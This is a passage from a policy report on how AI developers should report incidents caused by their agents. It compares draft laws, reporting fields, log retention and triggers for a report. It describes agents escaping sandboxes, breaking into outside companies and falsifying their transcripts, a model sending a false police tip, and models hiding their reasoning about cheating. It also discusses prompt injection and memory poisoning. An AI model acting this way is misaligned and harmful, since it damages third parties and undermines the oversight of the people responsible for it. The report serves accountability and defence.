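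Parnes is a founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company. His advice to monitor agents' credentials and keep more logs would create business for companies like his, though that does not make it wrong. He acknowledges that the practices include advice that laboratories notify victims. His criticism best supports separate guidance for organisations that agents might break into. NIST may address this, since MeriTalk reports that the agency plans further work on logging, evidence and information sharing.

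### Two bills in the House

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Nathaniel Moran of Texas, dates from 23 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte of California, dates from 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced its role in the break-in. The FRONTIER Act is 74 pages long, so it is very unlikely to have been written overnight in response.

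| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that the Commerce Department designates as posing significant risks | Any developer that has trained a model above a computing threshold similar to California's |
| Main triggers | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; some deception; catastrophic harm |
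| Deadline to Commerce | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | 72 hours |
| When Congress hears | Within 48 hours of receipt for reports of imminent or continuing serious harm, and within 30 days for supplemental reports | In a yearly anonymised summary |
| Use of a report against its author | Mostly barred | Not barred |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation, with each day counted separately | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
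| State reporting laws | No general override | Overridden |

The FRONTIER Act also requires a developer to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's, except that loss of control and unauthorised access to weights count even if nobody is hurt. This removes the main reason the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold. The bill does not define loss of control, but agents that leave their sandbox and attack another company would be a natural example.

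Moran's bill goes further because an attempt is enough. It exempts behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, provided that the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in public use. OpenAI might have claimed this exemption because it designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking. The claim would probably have failed, because OpenAI did not design the test to elicit attacks on Hugging Face, and some of the agents ran on a model it was already selling.

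Neither bill's deadline would have mattered much in July, since OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it. The bills would have mattered more in May, when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Under Moran's bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report this within seven days, more than five weeks before the break-in. That assumes that Commerce had designated the company and that the team's knowledge counted as the developer's. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to report would depend on whether an escape to the internet counts as a loss of control.

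OpenAI would have had until about 19 August to report the Medicare breach under Moran's bill, and until about 15 August under the FRONTIER Act if the breach counted as a loss of control. The report would have gone to the Commerce Department. Neither bill requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into, so Australia would have had to rely on American officials to pass on the warning.

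The breadth of Moran's bill is also its main weakness. Its clause on evading safeguards sets no minimum level of harm, so a coding agent that worked around a permission during ordinary use might trigger a report. Commerce would have to write rules that avoid unnecessary reporting, but it could still receive thousands of minor cases. The clause on near misses is much narrower, covering events that would have seriously endangered national security or public safety but for luck or some other outside circumstance.

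The FRONTIER Act does far more than require reports. It places developers in three tiers:

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Incident reports, and a transparency report with each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework, an annual independent audit and registration |
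| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

Under the bill, the Department of Commerce could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident, but not of a smaller one. The bill would give the department no general power to subpoena records about an incident. Moran's bill would allow subpoenas, but only to check that a company has met its reporting duties.

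The FRONTIER Act would also allow the secretary of commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary makes a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. These powers would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because the bill sets nearly the same high threshold for catastrophic risk as California does. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model for posing such a risk.

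In exchange for these federal rules, states would lose the power to impose their own duties on developers for incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still protect children from AI and regulate how businesses use it. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that failed to file them.

The override would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a way to receive reports. For up to six months, developers might have no duty to report to the states and no way to report to the federal government. Congress could fix this by delaying the override until the federal system is working.

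Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Both texts are the versions as introduced, awaiting committee action, and both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Force's deadline falls after that date, so it will be up to the next Congress to consider any law it recommends.

### Voluntary reports or a statute

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that it may produce more honest reports. Hoefer observes that a candid account of an incident states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers can learn from such an account, but a prosecutor or plaintiff can also use it against the company. A company required to report under threat of a fine may therefore have its lawyers disclose as little as the law allows. Voluntary standards are also easier to revise as agents change. Clayton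 wants candid dialogue that does not hold companies back.

That argument depends on legal protection, which the NIST, NSA and CISA practices do not provide. National Law Review notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, and advises companies to consider running their investigations under a lawyer's direction so that the findings stay protected. This advice is reasonable for a company, but it works against the open sharing the agencies want.

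The nearest existing model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which helps companies share information about digital threats with each other and the government. It also protects companies that monitor their networks for defence, since such monitoring might otherwise violate wiretapping or surveillance rules. The industry considers the Act essential, but on 12 November CNA reported that it was due to expire in December. The Act covers digital threats, so it may offer little protection to a developer that wants to describe its own agent's false police tip or unauthorised payment.

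The Act's expiry date also exposes a difficulty with the administration's approach. The Force can invite companies to report and ask federal agencies to be lenient, but it cannot stop a victim from suing or bind state prosecutors. Congress would have to provide reliable protection for voluntary reports, just as it would have to create a duty to report.

The main argument for a statute is the companies' record. OpenAI waited at least four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Anthropic has been more forthcoming, but it chose for itself what to search for and publish. A statute would apply the same deadline to every covered developer, including any that preferred to say nothing. It would also outlast a task force that the president can dissolve.

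A law can require companies to report incidents and still protect those that comply. Moran's bill would do this by barring courts from accepting the reports as evidence against the companies that filed them. Prosecutors and victims could still use evidence they found independently. The bill resembles the Australian committee's proposal and seems a better compromise than voluntary reporting without protection.

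But the bill probably protects companies too much, because it bars federal, state and local governments from using the information in a report "to regulate" the developer that submitted it. It makes an exception for preventing a risk to national security or public safety, but many agent incidents are too small to qualify easily. If a developer reported that poor network controls had let its agent submit false forms, a regulator might be unable to use that report to require better controls.

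## What a report on an agent incident should contain

Existing rules specify who must report an incident in much more detail than what the report must contain. California requires a short statement and three other items. The EU's Code of Practice adds a root cause analysis, but Ezell et al. objected that a draft of the Code did not explain how to conduct one or what information to base it on. Ezell et al. and Pustozerova et al. have each proposed a list of records that would help an investigator work out why an agent acted as it did.

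### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow their method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back to supervision and company policy. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

System factors are present before anyone gives the agent a task. They include the training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. Even the developer can find it hard to identify which factors caused an incident. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes that each seemed beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

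Contextual factors come from the particular use of the agent, such as a vague request, a tool that fails or allows too much access, or a web page that contains false information or hidden instructions.

Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent carries out its task. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), misunderstand what a subscription is (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or forget to handle errors (execution). Ezell and colleagues use these categories to classify behaviour and do not assume that models think as people do.

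One incident can have causes in all three groups, and each cause may need a different fix. For example, if hidden text on a website hijacks an agent, the developer can filter incoming text better, and the company using the agent can block the site.

To identify the cause, an investigator needs records of three kinds. Ezell and colleagues would put the less sensitive ones in the report and have developers and deployers keep the rest in case an investigator asks:

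| Records | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | Every input and output of the model and the other components, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, settings such as the random seed, and links to public documentation | Records of training, design and testing, and a log of changes between versions |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it can do and what access it needs | The agent's actual use of each tool, the results and errors, and how it gained access |

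EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates why an incident report should contain the agent's logs and the model's written reasoning. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe what happened, but they do not establish whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The logs and written reasoning might show which.

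A model's written reasoning can help identify all three kinds of cause, but it does not always reflect why the model acted as it did. In one study that Ezell and colleagues cite, penalising models for reasoning about cheating led some of them to hide it. Investigators should check the training records to see whether the developer penalised such reasoning, compare the model's reasoning with its actions, and rerun the incident with small changes. Anthropic did this for its own break-ins, and the results undermined its first explanation.

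The report should include the model version and settings, because reruns must use the same ones. If an incident is serious enough, Ezell and colleagues would let investigators work with the model on the developer's premises or through a secure connection. The report should also include the results of any reruns. Casar complained that Anthropic's reply to him mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about the results.

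### Memory, delegation and groups of agents

Pustozerova and colleagues designed their list for security incidents, in which an attacker compromises an agent. It has 17 fields, some of which the table combines:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Message histories | What did the user ask for, and how did the agent reply? |
| Reasoning | What did the model write before each action? |
| Data provenance | Where did outside information come from, and which version was it? |
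| Data reads and writes | What did the agent take from memory or other sources, and what did it change? |
| Autonomy, by design and in practice | What could the agent do without approval, and what did it do? |
| Trust boundaries | Which people, data and components did the system treat as trustworthy? |
| Tools, available and used | What could the agent use, and what inputs and results did each use involve? |
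| Effects on the operating system | What did the agent do to the machine itself? |
| Agent identity and authentication tokens | Whose permissions did each action rely on? |
| Delegation chain | Which person or agent started the task, and who passed it on? |
| Architecture, planned and actual | Which agents could take part, and which did? |
| Orchestration protocols | What rules governed the way agents shared work? |
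| Communication logs | What messages passed between agents? |

The memory fields matter because an attack can begin long before any harm occurs. An attacker might plant a false note in an agent's memory in one session, and the agent might act on it weeks later. A log of only the later session would show the agent correctly following its own notes.

Several fields distinguish what the designers planned from what happened. For example, a company may require a person to approve an agent's code, but this safeguard fails if that person approves everything without reading it. The delegation fields can show whether an agent exceeded its permissions or acted within permissions that were too broad.

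A report on an incident involving many agents must include records of the messages between them. Around 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the transcript of any single one would have shown little about how they divided the work.

A complete record can still be hard to interpret. A log might record that an agent clicked on a particular point of a web page, but not that the click approved a payment. Pustozerova and colleagues call this a semantic gap and recommend translating low-level events into actions a reader can understand. Doing this reliably is still an open research problem.

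In most of the known incidents in 2026, the agent itself was the intruder, with no outside attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that their description of the agent could also be used for these cases. That seems right, since an investigator needs the same record of what the agent did. But their list has no field for the organisations that the agent affected, so a report would need to add one.

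TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* describes a third list, the SAFE proposal, which more than 120 organisations support. It covers nine kinds of evidence, including human approvals. TinyFish warns that such a list also determines which incidents an institution can see. If a reporting form left out the agent's memory, for example, an attack on that memory might look like an unexplained mistake.

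### The OECD's general framework

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a form that countries could share. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including a portal for product recalls, and reduced them to 29. Only seven are compulsory:

- a title;
- a description;
- the AI system's connection to the incident;
- information about the person reporting;
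- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, and the names of the AI system and its developer are optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone can submit, because a bystander may not know which model was involved. Leaving them optional would be too lenient for a developer's report, because a developer should know all of this about its own agent.

Three of the optional criteria are particularly relevant to agents: the system's maximum autonomy, any interaction between several AI systems, and steps to reproduce the incident. But maximum autonomy describes what an agent could do without a person, which may differ from what it did during the incident. The form has no separate fields for memory, tool calls, delegation or an agent's identity. A developer could attach logs as supporting material, but the form has no prompt for them.

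The OECD framework records consequences much better than the two research proposals do. It covers severity, the people affected, the industry and any effect on critical infrastructure, so authorities can compare incidents across countries. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may want more detail about causes from organisations with privileged access. A report on an agent incident could therefore use the OECD's fields for the harm and the research proposals' fields for the cause.

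The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) illustrates the weakness of a record without logs. Its AI-generated summary attributes the break-ins by Anthropic's models to misconfigured test environments, which is close to the explanation that Anthropic largely withdrew in September.

### The Philadelphia tip as a worked report

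The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police is a useful test of these fields, because the harm was small and many of the facts are public. Most of the entries below come from The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which quotes Anthropic's report. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the police's findings and Anthropic's corrections. "Blank" means that neither the police statement nor the press accounts of Anthropic's report include the information.

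| Field | Public facts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Claude sent a false witness account through a police web form at 11.27 pm on 18 July 2026 | Complete |
| Harm | A spam filter stopped the tip, and police found no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems | Complete |
| Correction | Anthropic ended the test process and added a validation step for future tests | Complete |
| Model and system version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Partial: the scaffolding is unknown |
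| Task and instructions | Invent and perform sample tasks on random web pages | Partial: the full instructions are missing |
| Outside data | A page about an unsolved homicide | Partial: the case and the text Claude received are missing |
| Actions | The wording of the tip; name and contact fields left empty | Partial: the earlier steps are missing |
| Autonomy by design | No logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases or destructive submissions; forms not ruled out | Partial: any approval rules are missing |
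| Autonomy in practice | An automated test | Partial: no account mentions whether a person approved the submission |
| Delegation chain | Anthropic's test process, with Claude inventing the task | Partial: whoever started the process is unknown |
| Settings | | **Blank** |
| Available tools | | **Blank** |
| Reasoning | | **Blank** |
| Memory reads and writes | | **Blank** |
| Trust boundaries | | **Blank** |
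| Effects on the operating system | | **Blank** |
| Agent identity and tokens | | **Blank** |
| Other agents, protocols and messages | | **Blank** |

The public facts would easily satisfy the OECD's seven compulsory criteria, yet they leave several explanations open.

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, so Claude treated it as permitted. That would be a contextual cause. But Claude may also have misunderstood the form, perhaps taking it for a harmless exercise, which would be an error of understanding. Or it may have recognised that police would read the tip and sent it anyway, which would be an error of decision-making. The model's reasoning would help to tell them apart but would not be enough on its own.

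CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police* reports Anthropic as saying that the page contained no description of a suspect, yet Claude referred to one. Claude may have failed to notice that the description was missing. The scaffolding may have passed on only part of the page, so that Claude couldn't check. Or training may have made the model too willing to fill any form with plausible text. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need the exact text Claude received, and would then have to test the same model on other forms.

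The page may also have contained hidden instructions. That seems very unlikely on a police website, but only the page's text could rule it out.

How broad the fix must be depends on which explanation is correct. If the instructions were at fault, Anthropic could fix the problem by forbidding form submissions in that test. If training was at fault, the same model might also invent evidence when working for customers, and changing one test would not help them. Reporter.gr's Greek article *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that Anthropic has since developed tools that automatically detect and block such behaviour. This is a sensible precaution while the cause is uncertain, because it could work whichever explanation is right.

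Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be compulsory. The Philadelphia case suggests starting with the ones only the developer can fill in: the exact version, the instructions, the text the agent received, its tool calls and reasoning. The police could use their own records to describe the message and what happened to it.

### How long to keep the logs

A developer cannot supply these records if it has deleted them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. The Philadelphia tip came from Anthropic's own test, and the company still had the record. If a customer's agent had sent the tip under the 30-day rule, the log would have been deleted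 on about 17 August, six weeks before Anthropic discovered the tip.

The EU's AI Act requires logging throughout a system's lifetime and requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. These provisions cover high-risk systems, so in practice they will not apply before December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the provisions do not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A company could therefore keep logs for the required period and still be unable to explain an incident.

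Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs if an attack is slow. Suppose an attacker starts in January to gradually plant false details about a supplier in an agent's memory, and the agent pays the wrong account in August. By the time anyone notices, the company may have deleted the log of the first false entry.

Even a sudden break-in can go unnoticed for more than six months, as Anthropic's fourth one did. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after six months, it would have lost the evidence before it knew to look for it. The Code of Practice asks companies to keep documentation of a serious incident for five years, but that does not help if the logs are gone before anyone discovers the incident.

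*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that lawmakers specify what data frontier developers must preserve. GovAI also wants reporting rules to cover training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the known break-ins occurred. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that companies would extend when an incident needs investigation. They suggest keeping logs longer from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases.

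Keeping records longer costs money and conflicts with privacy rules against keeping more personal data than necessary. To save space, Pustozerova and colleagues would record only a version number for versioned data, and keep full copies of data that is unversioned or that the agent can alter. They consider efficient storage an unsolved problem. The privacy objection is probably weaker for internal tests, which need not involve customers' data, so internal tests seem a good place to require retention well beyond six months.

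Logs also have to be trustworthy. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified entries in their transcripts, and an attacker who knows what a company records can try to leave no trace. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant storage, which protects entries once they are written but can't guarantee that they were true or complete. A separate record of network traffic that the agent cannot edit would provide a check on the logs.

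### Tracing an action to an agent

GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution, which means establishing which agent took an action and who was responsible for it. An affected organisation first needs to know whose agent it was. Hugging Face could not work this out from its own logs, and the agents on DseWiki chose their own names. The developer then has to find the right agent among thousands or millions of runs.

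Pustozerova and colleagues would have developers record the identity behind every tool call, since an agent may act with a user's permissions or under a separate identity. With this record and the delegation chain, an investigator could trace an action back through any other agents to the person or process that started it.

The affected organisation needs an identifier it can see in its own logs. NIST's principles for giving each agent a traceable identity would help, but an agent that steals a password will appear to be the password's owner. The developer would then have to match the times and network addresses in the victim's logs with those in its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that clocks can differ between systems, so a report should specify the time zone and any known clock error.

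Authentication tokens are useful for tracing access, but anyone who reads a working token in a report can use it. It is safer to cancel the token and identify it in the report only by a label.

### Who should see which details

An authority that receives a report may need much more detail than it should publish. Activity logs can contain names, private messages and users' browsing histories, which Ezell and colleagues would redact from the initial report. For standardised reports, Pustozerova and colleagues prefer fixed categories to free text, with enough cases in each category that nobody can recognise an individual one. A public entry that combined "police", "homicide" and "web form" would identify the Philadelphia tip.

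Describing an incident in broad categories protects people but leaves out the details that explain it. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore suggest different levels of detail for publication, for reproducing an incident and for use in court. There is a precedent in European aviation rules, which make reporting compulsory but remove identities and avoid punishing the people who report.

Companies may also withhold information to protect trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues' division of the records helps, since investigators could examine scaffolding code or a model under secure conditions without copying it into a report. It also reduces a danger raised by Pustozerova and colleagues, that an attacker might cause an incident at a company that must report it, hoping the report will expose confidential information.

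Publishing only totals is safer but not foolproof. Suppose an authority announces five incidents of a certain type, and a dishonest company knows that it filed four of them itself. It can infer that the fifth belongs to a competitor:

5 − 4 = 1

Differential privacy, which adds small random changes to the published figures, would make the inference much less certain. A rule against publishing small totals would not prevent the inference, because the false reports raise the total.

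Details of an attack can help other attackers repeat it. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes giving such details only to people who need them to assess or repair the problem and can keep them secure. Any secrecy should rest on a specific risk and be open to later review, because a company could use a general exemption for security to hide its own mistakes long after it had repaired the flaw. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement to share vulnerabilities and threats, but the Future of Life Institute found its details and use unclear.

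An incident report can carry an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could hide confidential data inside a long report, or exploit an agent that files or analyses reports. For instance, if an attacker used hidden instructions to hijack one agent, the incident log might contain those instructions, and a regulator's agent could then follow them while summarising the log.

For agents generally, Pustozerova and colleagues cite research that recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing security in the system around it. A regulator could apply this by preventing the agent that reads reports from accessing the internet, sending messages or opening other companies' files.

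## Which events should be reported, and how soon

A developer has to notice an agent incident and then decide to report it before anyone outside the organization hears about it. Reporting deadlines govern only the decision to report. In most of the 2026 cases with known dates, noticing the incident took much longer than deciding to report it.

### How long each step took

All dates in the table below are in 2026 unless marked. The discovery and disclosure columns show days since the event, and the notification column shows days since discovery. A range means the developer has published only the month.

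| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notification of those affected | Disclosure to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August (182–242 days) | By 9 September (up to 39 days) | 9 September (221–251 days) |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | By 24 July (85–114 days) | From 27 July (3 days) | 30 July (91–120 days) |
| Gemini's break-ins at three companies | May | Probably around July | No date published | Around September (about four months) |
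| Attempt on RubyGems, as researchers describe it | May | Unknown | None published | 11 September, by researchers (103–133 days) |
| Messages on DseWiki | From 24 May | Unknown | None published | 4 September, by researchers (103 days) |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | 26 May | Around 26 May (about 0 days) | None published | 26 August (92 days) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (29 days) | 24 September, by Australia (97 days) |
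| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (0 days) | 21 July (10 days) |
| False homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 days) | 9 October (83 days) |
| Visa applications | One in May; 19 in August 2025 or 2026 | By 8 October (130–160 days for the one in May) | 8 October | By 10 October |

The dates for Gemini are the least certain. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Parnes counts about four months from the break-ins to Google's confirmation. Both can be right if Google learned of the break-ins around July.

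Most reporting deadlines run from discovery, so a company that fails to notice an incident for 72 days can still meet a 72-hour deadline. If such a deadline had applied to the false tip, Anthropic could have complied by telling the police on 1 October:

72 days to discover + 3 days to report = 75 days

Anthropic took nine days to tell the police, so it would have missed the deadline. But meeting it would have brought the warning forward by only six days out of 81.

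During the escape of 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet at about the time it happened, but the public heard nothing for three months. Better monitoring would not have helped, because the team had already seen the escape and no rule clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about it.

### Whether a duty to report needs a duty to monitor

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must tell its regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In 2018 attackers spent 75 days inside British Airways' systems before an outsider alerted the airline. The airline told the UK regulator the next day, well within the deadline. The regulator still fined British Airways £20 million in 2020, because the GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data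 secure. It considered the failure to detect the attack a severe failing.

SB 53 has no equivalent duty to monitor, and neither of the two House bills clearly creates one. A developer that never reads its logs would therefore have to report fewer incidents than one that reads them carefully. To avoid rewarding that neglect, a duty to report should come with a duty to monitor.

The monitoring can be simple, since Anthropic found its first three break-ins within about a day of starting to search. A law could require developers to record the network traffic of every test that might reach the internet, and to review the records within a week. If Anthropic had caught the false tip in such a review and reported it within 72 hours, the police would have heard by 28 July, ten days after the model sent it. Routine reviews would miss some incidents, as Anthropic's first search did, so it would be fairer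 to penalise developers for skipping a review than for missing an incident.

Lawmakers could also make the reporting period start earlier. The US privacy rule for healthcare treats a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The organisation is treated as knowing whatever any employee knows, or anyone who is its agent in the legal sense. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have been treated as knowing what its internal team saw in May, whether or not the team told the company's leaders. What a contractor's staff knew might count too, depending on the contract. Whether Anthropic had reported on time would then depend partly on who had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, which Casar asked without getting an answer.

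Nobody yet knows what "reasonable diligence" means for a company running billions of tests. Courts would work it out slowly, and until they did, companies would be unsure of their deadlines. A fixed review period is cruder but easier to follow. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a more general approach, preferred by some senators, that would let the secretary of commerce ask companies for evidence that they are taking reasonable precautions against harm. Those precautions could include monitoring, but companies would have more room to argue about how much was enough.

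### Which rules would have required a report

The next table assumes that each law or bill was in force and covered the developer, and that the developer had discovered the event. The answers are interpretations of the texts that no court has confirmed.

| Incident | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
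| Anthropic's four break-ins | No | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Gemini's break-ins | No | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Attempt on RubyGems | No | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Messages on DseWiki | No | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | No | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Medicare portal | No | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Hugging Face | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
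| False homicide tip | No | No | No | No |
| Visa applications | No | No | Arguable | No |

The state laws would have required almost no reporting. Fischer and Presta agree, writing that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. Illinois's law takes effect at the start of 2027 and sets the same 72-hour reporting deadline as New York's.

The entries in the EU column depend on whether the AI Act covers unreleased models and whether a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident. Those in the FRONTIER Act column depend on the phrase "loss of control", which is undefined. The argument for loss of control is strongest for Hugging Face, where the agents left their sandbox and coordinated an attack. It is weaker for Anthropic's break-ins, because the models pursued the task they had been given and nothing blocked their access to the internet.

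Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, covers the most events because an attempt to gain unauthorised access is enough to make an event reportable. The "yes" entries for the bill rest on the assumption that a company could not use the exemption for behaviour an evaluation was designed to elicit.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and borrows language from California's laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registered outside evaluators would also have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, that period starts when the evaluators finish their assessment, so this deadline also depends on when someone checks for the risk. The government could block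 a model only if it posed a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused that much harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

None of the four columns covers the false homicide tip, although the Philadelphia police complained about it more sharply than most victims complained about break-ins.

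### Five possible triggers

Requiring reports only when an agent has caused actual harm is the easiest rule to justify but the least useful for these cases. A duty to report any harm, however small, would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and Opus 4.7's deletion of a company's records, but probably not the Medicare portal, the RubyGems attempt or the false tip. The tip did no harm only because a spam filter caught it. Otherwise, detectives might have spent days on a witness who did not exist. Under this rule, the developer's duty to report would depend on how well someone else's filter worked, even though the model's behavior would be the same in either case.

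Unauthorised access to an outside system is a much better trigger for reporting. It covers every break-in in the table, and a developer can often establish access from network records within hours, without knowing why the agent acted. The rule should depend only on whether the system's owner had permitted the access, regardless of intent. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law does require intent.

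This trigger would also catch some minor events, such as Claude bypassing a paywall to reach public voter totals. It would miss the wiki messages, the false tip and the visa applications, because the agents used pages open to anyone.

A rule requiring a report when an agent evades oversight would have covered the early warnings at OpenAI, where agents tried to get out of their test environment on 8 May, succeeded by 26 May, and took over the package service in late June. The rule fits Anthropic's break-ins poorly, because the connection to the internet was already open. It would also miss the Medicare breach if the agent had permission to use the internet, as it seems to have had, because the agent got past Australia's controls rather than OpenAI's.

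Such a trigger also needs a minimum level of seriousness. A coding agent that tries a second command after the first is refused has, in a sense, worked around a control. The word "significant" in the federal definition of a control incident excludes such trivial cases, but the developer has to judge what is significant.

Near misses are harder to define because almost any mistake could have caused harm in some circumstances. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines them broadly, as any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. That definition suits research but is too broad for companies to use in compulsory reporting. The federal guidance's narrower definition is more workable. The escape of 26 May would count as a near miss under almost any definition, and so would the RubyGems attempt if the researchers are right about it.

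The last candidate is any event that changes the understanding of risk, which Arnold and Llerena propose as the main principle for reporting. They would include information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that reveals a failure of safety or security. Developers would have to report loss of control or deception, but also events that involve neither. This principle covers the Hugging Face incident whether or not the agents deceived OpenAI. It also covers the Medicare breach and Anthropic's break-ins, and arguably the tip, since a model that invents evidence on a police form might do the same for a customer.

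The weakness is that the developer decides what is surprising. A company that wanted to avoid reporting an escape could claim it had expected one from a capable model, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. The principle also implies that the tenth similar break-in matters less than the first. Arnold and Llerena accept this, and want regulators to be able to stop requiring reports of event types that are well understood. That makes sense for a regulator trying to learn about AI, but later victims still have as much need to be told about a break-in as the first victim did.

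These triggers work best together. Unauthorised access and serious evasion of a developer's controls are specific enough to enforce with fines. The broader principle could cover events that nobody foresaw when the law was written. To cover the Philadelphia case, lawmakers would need to add uninstructed or false submissions to a public authority or emergency service. This would be a small addition, and such submissions are easy to recognise.

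### The case for near misses and internal use

Researchers, affected companies, a government tester and the developers themselves revealed this year's incidents. GovAI argues that this points to gaps in the reporting rules, because several jurisdictions already had such rules when the incidents happened. It wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

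The events at OpenAI are good evidence that near misses should be reported. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent that tried to break out on 8 May had unintentionally been given an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files it could not reach. The attempt failed and harmed nobody. In the following weeks other agents escaped for similar reasons, and the break-in at Hugging Face came 64 days after the first attempt. Any one of these events might have looked like an oddity in a single test, but together they showed that agents with impossible tasks kept attacking the same service.

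Hoefer makes the general point that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident reveals what failed once. Collected reports could also show which safeguards work and which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm. Insurers could use that evidence to set premiums, and courts could use it to decide whether a developer should have foreseen a failure.

It is less certain that a report in May would have prevented the attack in July. OpenAI already had the information and did not act on it in time, so a regulator would have needed to understand its significance faster than the company did. Other developers might have benefited more, because a warning that agents were breaking out of test environments could have led Anthropic to check its own connections before July.

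A reporting rule limited to released products would miss incidents during developers' internal use, where the most capable agents run first. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. They also expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as developers use AI to speed up their research.

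### Too many reports, or too few

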